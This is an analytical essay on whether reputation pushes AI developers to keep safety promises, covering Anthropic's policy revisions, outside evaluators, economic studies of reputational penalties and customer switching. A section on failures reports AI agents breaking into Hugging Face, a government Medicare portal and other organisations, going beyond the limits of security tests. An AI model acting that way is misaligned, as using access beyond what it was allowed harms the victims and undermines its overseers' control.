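An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". In October 2024 the company had changed the system so that the levels referred to increasingly strict sets of safeguards, and it no longer had to define them in advance. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its policy whenever it liked, saying that the board had to approve any revision in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company accountable. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered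 that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was nearing a threshold, and that these were still missing.

If the 2024 revision removed the promise, as Anthropic maintains, the release in May 2025 was not a breach, but the company had weakened its policy seven months earlier. The change was public, but Anthropic's web page of policy changes did not mention it. To find it, a reader had to open a linked PDF that marked every edit to the text, which few customers would do.

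Anthropic's later account makes the change even harder to see. In its 2026 post, the company wrote that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and "hoped to develop them in more detail" later. The post does not mention that the company had once committed to doing so by a particular point.

### The end of the pause commitment

The second revision was much easier to notice. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy. Earlier versions required matching safeguards for any model that crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic treated important safeguards as requirements for training and launching new models, and it would have to stop if it could not meet them.

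Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plans go into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets it describes as public goals "rather than being hard commitments". It says it will grade its own progress towards them. The post does not mention a pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

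Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, which made it hard to persuade others that a model was dangerous. Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. A company acting alone might be unable to put the safeguards for higher levels in place. Anthropic cited a study by RAND, a research organisation, which described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The company said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

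It also added promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers of its models and the safeguards in use, and to submit these reports to outside reviewers in certain circumstances. Its models at the time did not require outside review, though it was already running trials of such reviews.

Whether dropping the pause broke a promise depends on what Anthropic had promised in 2023. The company says it always meant the policy to be a "living document". It changed the policy openly, before reaching the levels it was worried about, and gave its reasons. On that reading, Anthropic weakened its promise rather than broke it, and the Seoul commitments allow signatories to weaken their frameworks if they explain the changes.

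The objection is that a promise to pause requires no sacrifice until a model is dangerous and competitors are pressing ahead. If a company may withdraw the promise as that moment approaches, it has hardly promised anything. People who trusted Anthropic in 2023 because of what it said it would do under pressure have reason to feel misled, whatever the procedure for amendments. Obsolete had already asked in 2025 what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny.

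The first view fits the policy's wording better, and the second explains why people valued the policy. Unlike in 2025, outsiders didn't have to compare old PDFs to learn of the revision, because Anthropic announced it. But someone who read only the announcement could still have missed that the pause was gone.

### Who finds out about failures

Safety failures give some idea of how well outsiders can see what happens inside these companies, even when no promise is involved. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's corporate structure, says the agents carried out more than 17,000 separate actions that weekend. Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI held the records that explained the attack, but its own technical report says it did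 not find until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

Other incidents took longer to emerge. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured security tests. Anadolu Agency reported that some of the tests dated back to April. The Hugging Face case prompted a series of similar admissions, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among them. OpenAI's agents had got into a Medicare portal there in June, and the government received a report in September. OpenAI (2026) described two further cases on 4 August in which outside testing partners found that models had gone beyond the limits of a test.

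A delay of a few months does little to weaken the threat of losing business. For Northgate, even a two-year delay lowered the limit by only a fifth. The greater danger is that nobody ever finds out. Break-ins have victims, who keep logs and have good reason to examine them. When a developer skips a promised test, there may be no victim to investigate, so broken promises probably go unnoticed more often than these incidents did.

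### Trackers and journalists

Academics such as Wang and colleagues, and non-profits such as the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, check companies' safety promises against what the companies have published. These checks take few resources and anyone can repeat them, but they work only when there is public evidence of whether a promise was kept.

Journalists can also talk to insiders, who may be the only people who know a test was skipped. Companies have sometimes made it hard for insiders to speak. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's contracts barred departing employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI removed the clauses after the report.

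Some outsiders who monitor AI developers have interests of their own. Obsolete's reporter disclosed funding from the Omidyar Network, which has invested in Anthropic. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) ends with a note that the magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. These facts don't show that the reporting is wrong, but a criticized company can use them to cast doubt on it.

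In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) asked whether news coverage alone could get developers to make safe products. In their model, developers choose whether to make a safe product, and users choose whether to adopt it without knowing whether it is safe. In one example, a developer gains 0.4 when a user adopts its product, and making the product safe costs 0.2. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one.

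Users can adopt everything, refuse everything or follow the media. Good media investigate developers and judge them correctly 90 per cent of the time, but following them reduces the user's payoff by 0.05. Following bad media carries no such penalty, but their judgements are no more accurate than a coin toss. Over time, both users and developers shift towards strategies with above-average payoffs.

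Suppose all users follow good media. A safe developer then wins nine users in ten and earns 0.36 − 0.2 = 0.16 per encounter. An unsafe one wins only the users whom the media mislead and earns 0.04. If all users adopt blindly, the safe developer earns 0.2 and the unsafe one 0.4. More generally, if all users follow media that are right with probability q, safety pays when:

(2q − 1) × 0.4 > 0.2

The media must therefore be right more than 75 per cent of the time, even if every user follows its reports. The term 2q − 1 is the gap between a safe and an unsafe developer's chances of winning a user. Wrongly accusing a safe developer narrows this gap as much as failing to identify an unsafe one.

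Users also have less reason to follow news about developers when most of them behave well. With these numbers, once more than about 88 per cent of developers are safe, checking is not worth the effort and users do better to adopt everything. Unsafe developers then become more common by exploiting these users, which makes good media worth following again, and the cycle repeats. In Mailath and Samuelson's work, customers' overconfidence similarly gives a firm an opportunity to cut corners.

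The cycle is the better of two outcomes. The example cycled when Correia da Fonseca and colleagues started it with half the developers safe, but when they started it with 45 per cent safe, it collapsed until no developer was safe and no user adopted anything. In a variant where safety and good media each cost 0.1, 38.6 per cent of the nearly 1.2 million starting points they tried ended in collapse. Simulations in which players occasionally tried a new strategy at random could recover, but cooperation broke down if safety cost more than about 0.25 or good media more than about 0.35.

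Correia da Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the media can act as a "soft regulator" under the right conditions. Accuracy is the hardest of these conditions to meet in practice. Ninety per cent accuracy seems reasonable on a question such as whether a company has published a report, but a good journalist without a source inside the company may do little better than chance on whether it has secured its model weights. The model covers only products that harm the people who use them, so every user has a personal reason to follow the news.

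Someone must also pay for investigations. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion model that adds regulators and treats the media as players with their own interests. When investigating was unprofitable for the media, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. When the media investigated properly, developers had less room to ignore safety, but regulators put less effort into their own checks.

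### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can examine things that journalists cannot. For years, developers have let specialist organisations test models before release. One of the best known is METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigate. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site, over three visits. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator described the agents' work as often incomplete, wrong or overconfident.

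On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more ambitious promise, to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same that month. Embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch a model in training and talk to the people building it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators could verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments. If they did, outsiders could learn about tests and security measures that leave no public trace.

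By late November both companies had begun arranging outside evaluation. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

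Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (2026), although Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess and should accept no reward that depends on their findings. Accenture would fail the first condition because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) points out.

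METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that the companies give it free use of their models. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

OpenAI's agreements give outside assessors much less access than employees have. Assessors have no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system, an outside researcher told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's team may speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to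 speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. Transluce has six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four organisations has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises. Mowshowitz still welcomed the agreements as a voluntary first step with credible partners.

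Altman's pledge is a safety promise, and it was easy to check because critics could compare it with the agreements' terms within a day of their becoming public. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" and said the company now wanted to abandon it quietly. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it may still keep the pledge.

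In October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak and a colleague believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. But if staff conclude that talking to evaluators is risky, the evaluators will miss much of what they should be able to learn from being embedded in the company.

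Evaluators' freedom to publish matters as much as their access, because outsiders can react only to findings that reach them. Sources told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide their own conclusions and what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removes only confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it has made major cuts.

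Apollo's terms contain a more unusual restriction, which bars it from publishing anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Developers can limit the evidence that outside reviewers publish, as Anthropic did with METR's report of 5 November. METR had studied internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks, under an arrangement separate from the embedded evaluations. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,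 wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the report with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and concluded that the company appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR could hardly have given her the basis for that judgement if it had not had access to Anthropic's internal data. Readers who wanted to test the judgement had to rely on METR's conclusions or wait for Anthropic's own analysis of where it stood against the policy, which McCandlish promised within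 weeks.

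## Whom must a broken promise hurt before a company pays for it?

If outsiders find out that a company has broken its word, whether it loses business may depend on whom the breach hurt. Economists have measured reputational penalties in older industries, where the victims range from a company's own shareholders to people who live near its factories.

### Separating reputation from fines

The usual method is an event study, which compares a company's share price around a piece of news with what the market would have predicted without it. Researchers first work out how the share normally moves with the whole market, often from about a year of daily prices. They then calculate the abnormal return on the day of the news:

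abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β (beta) is how much the share price usually moves when the market moves by 1 per cent, and α (alpha) is its usual daily change when the market is flat.

Suppose Northgate's shares are worth $100 billion when a regulator announces that the company misled customers about how it stores their data. The regulator fines Northgate $0.5 billion and orders it to pay the customers $0.7 billion. That day the market rises by 1 per cent but Northgate's shares fall by 3 per cent. If β is 1.2 and α is zero, the shares would otherwise have risen by 1.2 per cent, so the abnormal return is −4.2 per cent, which is an abnormal loss of $4.2 billion for shareholders. Subtracting the $1.2 billion in fine and compensation leaves an estimated reputational penalty of $3 billion.

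Accounting fraud requires another subtraction, because part of the fall only corrects a share price that overstated profits had made too high. If Northgate had overstated its profits and this correction came to $1 billion, the reputational penalty would be $2 billion.

Because the estimate is a remainder, it includes any loss the researchers did not subtract, such as managers' time spent on the investigation or lost profit from a practice the company must now stop. It is also a forecast by investors, who may misjudge how customers will react. If the news leaked early, the share price will already have fallen and the estimate will be too low.

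### Fraud and pollution

False accounts directly hurt investors, and companies that publish them pay heavily. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 enforcement actions that US authorities began over misstated accounts between 1978 and 2002. Share prices fell by an average of 25 per cent in a single day at the first news of a problem.

For 384 of the companies, there was enough data to divide up the losses. Fines and settlements with shareholders made up about 9 per cent of the total, and the correction of inflated prices about 25 per cent. The other two-thirds, roughly $102 billion, was the reputational penalty. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, another 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 through damage to its reputation. Regulators fined only 47 of the 585 companies,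 so a company that considered only the risk of a fine would have badly underestimated the cost of being caught.

These figures could be wrong in either direction. About half of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, which hid some of their losses. But a fraud may also reveal that a business has worse prospects than anyone thought, and a simple correction for overstated assets could miss that. Karpoff and colleagues tried other ways of estimating the correction and still attributed most of the loss to reputation.

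The penalty was larger for companies that relied more on implicit contracts, which are expectations not written into an enforceable agreement. For example, a customer may expect a manufacturer to supply compatible parts years after a sale, and false accounts give that customer a reason to worry too.

The victims of pollution often have no dealings with the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, give the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen downstream, but if they never bought the company's products, they can't punish it by refusing to buy them. Its customers can, but they have little reason to, because the quality of the plating hasn't changed.

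There were also reasons to expect a penalty. Some customers care about the environment for its own sake, and a company that falsifies its pollution records might make others wonder what it hides about its products.

But Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, concluded that most of the punishment comes from legal penalties. The figures here come from a summary of the same title by Mirova, an asset manager. In a sample of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, the first report of an allegation cut the share price by 1.69 per cent on average. The researchers also compared share-price losses with legal costs, using fines documented for 148 of the cases. Legal costs averaged 2.26 per cent of a company's market value, while the average share-price loss in that comparison was 0.62 per cent. When they left out cases that the press first reported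 at settlement, they could attribute about a fifth of the loss to reputation, but could not distinguish that fifth from zero.

In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. They also applied the method to more recent violations. Share prices fell less than after the earlier ones, and the average reputational penalty was again statistically insignificant. Wehrly worked on both papers, so the check was not fully independent.

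### The same regulators, different victims

Fraud and pollution differ in more than whom they hurt. False accounts suggest that managers lied, for instance, while a chemical spill may be an accident. Comparing cases within one industry removes some of these differences. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) does this with British cases from 2001 to 2011.

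At the time, British financial regulators usually kept an investigation secret until they had decided on the fine and any compensation. Shareholders there rarely sued. Investors therefore learned from a single announcement both what the company had done and what it would have to pay. Armour and colleagues discarded cases in which the news had leaked or something else might have moved the share price, leaving 40.

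In 26 of them the company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable mortgage products. In the other 14 it had wronged outsiders, for example by failing to guard against money laundering. The average results, as a percentage of the company's market value, were:

| | Customers or investors wronged | Outsiders wronged |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal share-price change over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% (not significant) |
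| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0% |
| Reputational penalty | 2.31% | None detected |

Regulators fined companies more heavily, relative to their size, for wronging outsiders, but investors did not lower their valuations of those companies. Across all 40 cases, the reputational penalty was 1.41 per cent of market value, which is about nine times the average fine, or five times the fine and compensation together.

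Investors may have ignored the offences against outsiders because they were minor. Half of the 14 cases involved failures to report transactions properly, and some led to fines of only £100,000. Armour and colleagues partly addressed this objection by adjusting for the size of the payment, the company's size and industry, and whether the case came after the start of the financial crisis. Wronging customers or investors still added about 1.5 percentage points to the loss. But payment size is only a rough guide to how serious an offence was, and 14 cases is a small sample. The research on pollution is less open to this objection because it covers some grave harm, including a ruptured tank that spread radioactive gas over part of eastern Oklahoma in 1986.

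The British results also suggest that investors don't generally expect customers to distrust a company because it wronged outsiders. If investors had expected customers to conclude that a bank that ignores its duty to stop money laundering might cheat them too, the bank's share price should have fallen. A column on the research at VoxEU argued that regulators should therefore impose much larger penalties for wrongs against outsiders than for wrongs against customers and investors.

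### What happened when climate targets lapsed

All of these companies had broken laws or regulations. Voluntary climate targets are a closer parallel to AI developers' safety promises, because the law generally did not require companies to set them and they mainly benefit the public. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Of these, 88 missed their targets, and the targets of another 320, or 31 per cent, disappeared.

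Finland's national airline, Finnair, had one of the targets that disappeared. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's financial statements did not mention the target in 2020. Finnair had set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

Missing a target resembles breaking a promise, although a company can try hard and still miss. When a target disappears, it is more like quietly weakening a promise, because anyone who had relied on the target would have to remember it and look for the result to notice.

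Hardly anyone seems to have checked whether companies met their emissions targets. The media covered only three of the 88 companies that missed them. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports no significant change in these companies' share prices or trading volume, and no significant harm from shareholder proposals, hostile coverage or lower environmental scores.

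Companies had, however, benefited from announcing the targets. *Accountability of corporate emissions reduction targets*, a working-paper version of the research, found that media sentiment and environmental scores improved when companies first reported them. A company that gets credit for making a promise and loses nothing by breaking it has a reason to make promises it doesn't intend to keep. Climate targets have remained popular. Tonello (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84 per cent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, disclosed one by 2025, but warns that many of these targets were at risk.

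The lack of a significant reaction does not prove there was none. With only 88 failures, a small effect would be hard to detect, and investors may have seen some of the failures coming for years. We also can't tell whether people didn't know about the failures or didn't care. In the condition for deterrence, either d, the chance of detection, or θ, the share of business lost, could have been close to zero. Jiang and colleagues suggest low awareness as a possible explanation, in which case better publicity could help.

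Research on pollution gives some reason to doubt that publicity would be enough. Newspapers had reported every violation in the sample, but the companies suffered no clear reputational penalty.

Companies that have volunteered to protect the public may have done so to please a regulator. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied 33/50, a US government programme for voluntary pollution reduction. Their evidence supports the theory that regulators rewarded participants with less scrutiny and that companies joined in the hope of this reward. People who were harmed by pollution but were not the polluter's customers could not take their business elsewhere, but a regulator acting for them could offer the company less scrutiny in return for joining.

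### When one company's breach costs its rivals

So far, each company has borne the losses from its own misconduct. But buyers sometimes know the reputation of an industry better than that of any company in it. Klein and Leffler, who showed that a firm needs quasi-rents to stay honest, also considered what happens when buyers cannot identify individual producers. In that case, a producer that lowers its quality keeps all of the savings, while the resulting loss of sales is spread across all producers. Each producer therefore has a reason to lower its quality, even though all of them would be better off if none did.

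When Northgate alone faced the consequences of cutting outside testing short, the threat of losing business could deter any gain up to $2.25 billion. If there are ten developers of equal size and customers cannot tell which of them are careful, the same amount of business disappears, but each developer loses only a tenth of it. Northgate's expected loss falls to $225 million, and the threat can deter only gains up to that amount.

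The nine rivals share the other loss of about $2 billion, which gives them a reason to police Northgate. They could inspect its testing or threaten to expel it from a trade association. But each stands to lose only $225 million, so each would prefer that the others pay for the inspections and risk a quarrel with Northgate.

A group's bad reputation can also long outlast the members who caused it. Tirole (1996), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, modelled a group whose members have individual track records that outsiders see only imperfectly, so outsiders also judge each member by the group's past behaviour. New members can then suffer for what their predecessors did. Because good behaviour earns them less trust, they have less reason to behave well, and the group's bad reputation persists. A careful AI developer that entered the market after a series of scandals could face the same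 difficulty.

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. A few years later the main US trade association tried to repair that shared reputation by introducing Responsible Care, a set of principles and management practices that its members had to adopt. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the pollution records of members with those of other chemical companies. Members had not improved faster than non-members, and there was evidence that they had improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. The companies had a strong shared interest in a better reputation, but a member that did little could still benefit from the programme's good name.

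AI developers' customers know whose model they are using and can switch to another, so a developer's reputation is more individual than an anonymous producer's. But few customers can judge which developer does better safety work, so a serious accident at one developer could make customers or governments more suspicious of the whole industry. Anthropic has warned that another developer's accident could hurt it.

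How much developers share a reputation also affects how rivals respond to a broken promise. If customers abandon only the developer that broke its promise, its rivals gain business, so they have a strong reason to publicise the breach but little reason to prevent it. If customers lose confidence in AI generally, rivals would rather prevent the breach, but once it has happened, they may prefer that nobody hears about it.

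### Which AI promises should hold best

If AI developers' customers and investors behave like those in other industries, reputation should do more to make developers keep promises meant to benefit buyers than promises meant to benefit the public.

| What the developer promises | Who suffers most directly from a breach | Expected reputational penalty |
|---|---|---|
| To keep customers' data confidential | Customers | Large |
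| To test that a model works reliably | Customers | Large |
| To protect model weights from theft | Investors and the public | Moderate, if anyone finds out |
| To prevent a model from helping people to build weapons | The public | Small |
| To stop development if it might lose control of a model | The public | Small |

A hospital that learns its AI supplier has leaked patients' records will worry about signing another contract with it, even if the leak affected only other hospitals. The hospital has much less at stake if the supplier skipped a test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the model will summarise medical notes just as well.

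The theft of model weights could hurt both the developer and the public. Weights are expensive to produce, and a competitor that stole them could undercut the developer, so even investors who cared nothing about public safety would want the company to guard them. But those investors might want weaker protection than the public needs, because the worst uses of a stolen model could harm people with no stake in the company.

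The prediction concerns typical cases. A company may buy AI services from a developer partly because of the developer's stance on safety, and some investors have moral objections of their own. In the studies of pollution, customers and investors with similar views did not make enough difference to show up in the average.

A more fundamental objection is that AI could cause harm on a larger scale than any polluter has. A large enough catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, would kill a developer's customers as well as outsiders, and investors would probably lose money through lawsuits, new regulation or a collapse in demand. Both groups therefore ought to care about these promises.

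Customers would have reason to care about the danger, but that doesn't give them much reason to leave. If a bank's customers move to another bank, they escape its bad products. A hospital that stops buying from a reckless AI developer remains just as exposed to a pandemic caused with that developer's AI, unless enough other customers leave to change what the developer does.

Investors are different because they could lose their stake in the company. Whether they would insist that it keep a promise depends on how much they think breaking it would raise the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose Northgate can earn an extra $1.5 billion by skipping a promised test, and a catastrophe would wipe out its $90 billion in future profits. If skipping the test raises the chance of catastrophe by one in 1,000, shareholders' expected loss is only $90 million, so they do better if the company skips it. They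 would want the company to run the test only if skipping it raised the chance by more than about one in 60.

Investors who believed the risk was that high would want Northgate to run the test whether or not it had promised to. Their concern would make the company more careful about dangers they take seriously, but wouldn't make it keep its promises about the rest. The calculation also leaves out most of the damage, because Northgate's shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. A catastrophe that cost the public $10 trillion would cost them no more as shareholders than one that only bankrupted the company.

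## Do customers leave developers that weaken or break safety promises?

Customers will punish a developer for going back on a safety promise only if they know about the promise, care about it and can switch to another supplier without losing much. Research on older industries suggests that many won't care if the promise mainly protects strangers. Records now exist of which AI apps people delete and which AI developers businesses pay. These records are more reliable than opinion polls, because people who tell a pollster they worry about AI safety may still renew their subscriptions. But they rarely show why a customer left or stayed.

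### The rush away from ChatGPT

Consumers reacted most visibly at the end of February 2026. Anthropic had refused to lift its restrictions on military use of its models, and on Friday 27 February OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon instead. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported this reaction using figures from Sensor Tower, which sells data on app use.

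On the Saturday, US uninstalls of ChatGPT were almost four times Friday's total. Over the four days to 3 March, they averaged about three times their usual level. US downloads of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, doubled in two days and overtook ChatGPT's for the first time on 2 March. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described ChatGPT's reputation with consumers as damaged.

The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. Its daily US users fell by 13 per cent on Saturday and another 5 per cent on Sunday, but they were only 2 per cent below the previous week's level, so most of the drop was probably the normal weekend dip. Lee also reports that US visits to ChatGPT's website were 17 per cent lower on 1 March than on 23 February, but that compares a Sunday with a Monday. Downloads had risen by 14 per cent on the Friday, so even after falling all weekend they were only about 6 per cent below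 Thursday's level.

Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose by 3 per cent on Monday 2 March, while Claude's rose by 10 per cent. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so it added roughly 18 times as many daily users.

Lee's figures end on 3 March, when uninstalls were still rising, so they can't show how many people came back. They also show that Claude was becoming more popular before the dispute peaked. It ranked 124th in Apple's US app store on 28 January, and most of its climb to first place happened before 22 February.

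A campaign called QuitGPT had been urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions since early February. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that the campaign's organisers objected to political donations by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and to the US immigration agency's use of an OpenAI model to screen job applicants, but neither complaint concerned a safety promise.

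The campaign first claimed 17,000 pledges. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* reported the later figure of 700,000 but noted that nobody had independently verified it. *Raving Against the Machine*, a sympathetic account, puts cancellations at over four million.

At $20 a month, 700,000 cancelled subscriptions would cost OpenAI $168 million a year and four million would cost $960 million. The larger sum is only about 2.4 per cent of the $40 billion a year OpenAI was reportedly earning by August. The true loss was probably smaller, since some people who sign a pledge don't follow through.

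OpenAI's consumer business was also weakening before any boycott. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reports that ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market for AI apps fell from 69.1 to 45.3 per cent in the year to January 2026. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) cited Deutsche Bank data showing that spending on ChatGPT subscriptions in the main European markets had been flat for four months. Some of the people who left in March would probably have left anyway.

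Still, the backlash seems to have affected OpenAI. Within days Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote, "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He announced plans to amend the contract and said the Pentagon would not use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. He may have been responding to pressure from staff or politicians, but if he feared losing more users, the threat of a boycott worked before the boycott had cost the company much.

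Consumers can evidently react within a day to news they hear about and care about. But the Pentagon deal was front-page news and easy to understand. Missing safety reports and revised policy documents are neither, and none has led to a comparable number of uninstalls.

Consumer boycotts also affect only part of a developer's income. At Anthropic, about 40 million smaller customers, including small businesses, provide 26 per cent of revenue, according to the research firm Sacra. The other 74 per cent comes from customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year. Losing consumers could still hurt Anthropic's business sales later. In its October 2026 prospectus for a public share sale, the company called individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like Claude at home ask for it at work, The New Republic (2026) reports.

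### What matters to business buyers

The most detailed public record of what businesses buy comes from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software. Every month, its economists calculate the share of its customers that paid each AI developer any amount. Sizov (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, that the data cover more than 70,000 US businesses but lean towards technology companies and miss large firms that manage their spending through other providers.

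Ramp offers a tool for switching between AI models (The Stack, 2026), so it benefits if businesses believe that switching is easy. It also wrote one edition of its monthly report with Coatue, an investment firm.

Ramp's data suggest that switching AI suppliers is easy. *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of the businesses that paid OpenAI or Anthropic paid both, and that 43 per cent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, called the cost of switching between the two companies' models "minimal".

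Contracts don't seem to keep many customers from leaving either. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that businesses that had seen OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts said buyers had the stronger negotiating position and the terms were not very restrictive. But some of Anthropic's large customers have agreed to spend a minimum amount over one or more years.

A business that already pays two developers can move work from one to the other without finding a new supplier. It loses much less by leaving than the hospital that relied on Northgate's model would, so its threat to leave is more believable. Many businesses could leave easily, so if few of them leave over safety, the difficulty of switching is probably not the main reason.

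Many customers do switch developers to save money. Holmes's *Why Some Companies Are Canceling ChatGPT Subscriptions* describes companies looking for the cheapest chatbot for their workers. In Axios's *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating".

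Price also held back Fable 5, which Anthropic released in the summer of 2026 as its most capable model. It cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time. AI developers charge by the token, a small piece of text. A month after the launch, Fable 5 accounted for only 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis*.

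Sizov also quotes Kharazian's second reason for Fable's slow start, which was that Anthropic had to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days. Kharazian attributed this requirement to regulators. The explanation fits the pattern in older industries, where customers reacted to wrongs that affected them. But Fable's high price makes it hard to tell how many buyers the data rule put off.

Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that safety sells because businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. Businesses probably do want such models, since a model that ignores instructions is a worse product. But a business can want a controllable model for its own work without caring whether Anthropic would pause development to protect the public.

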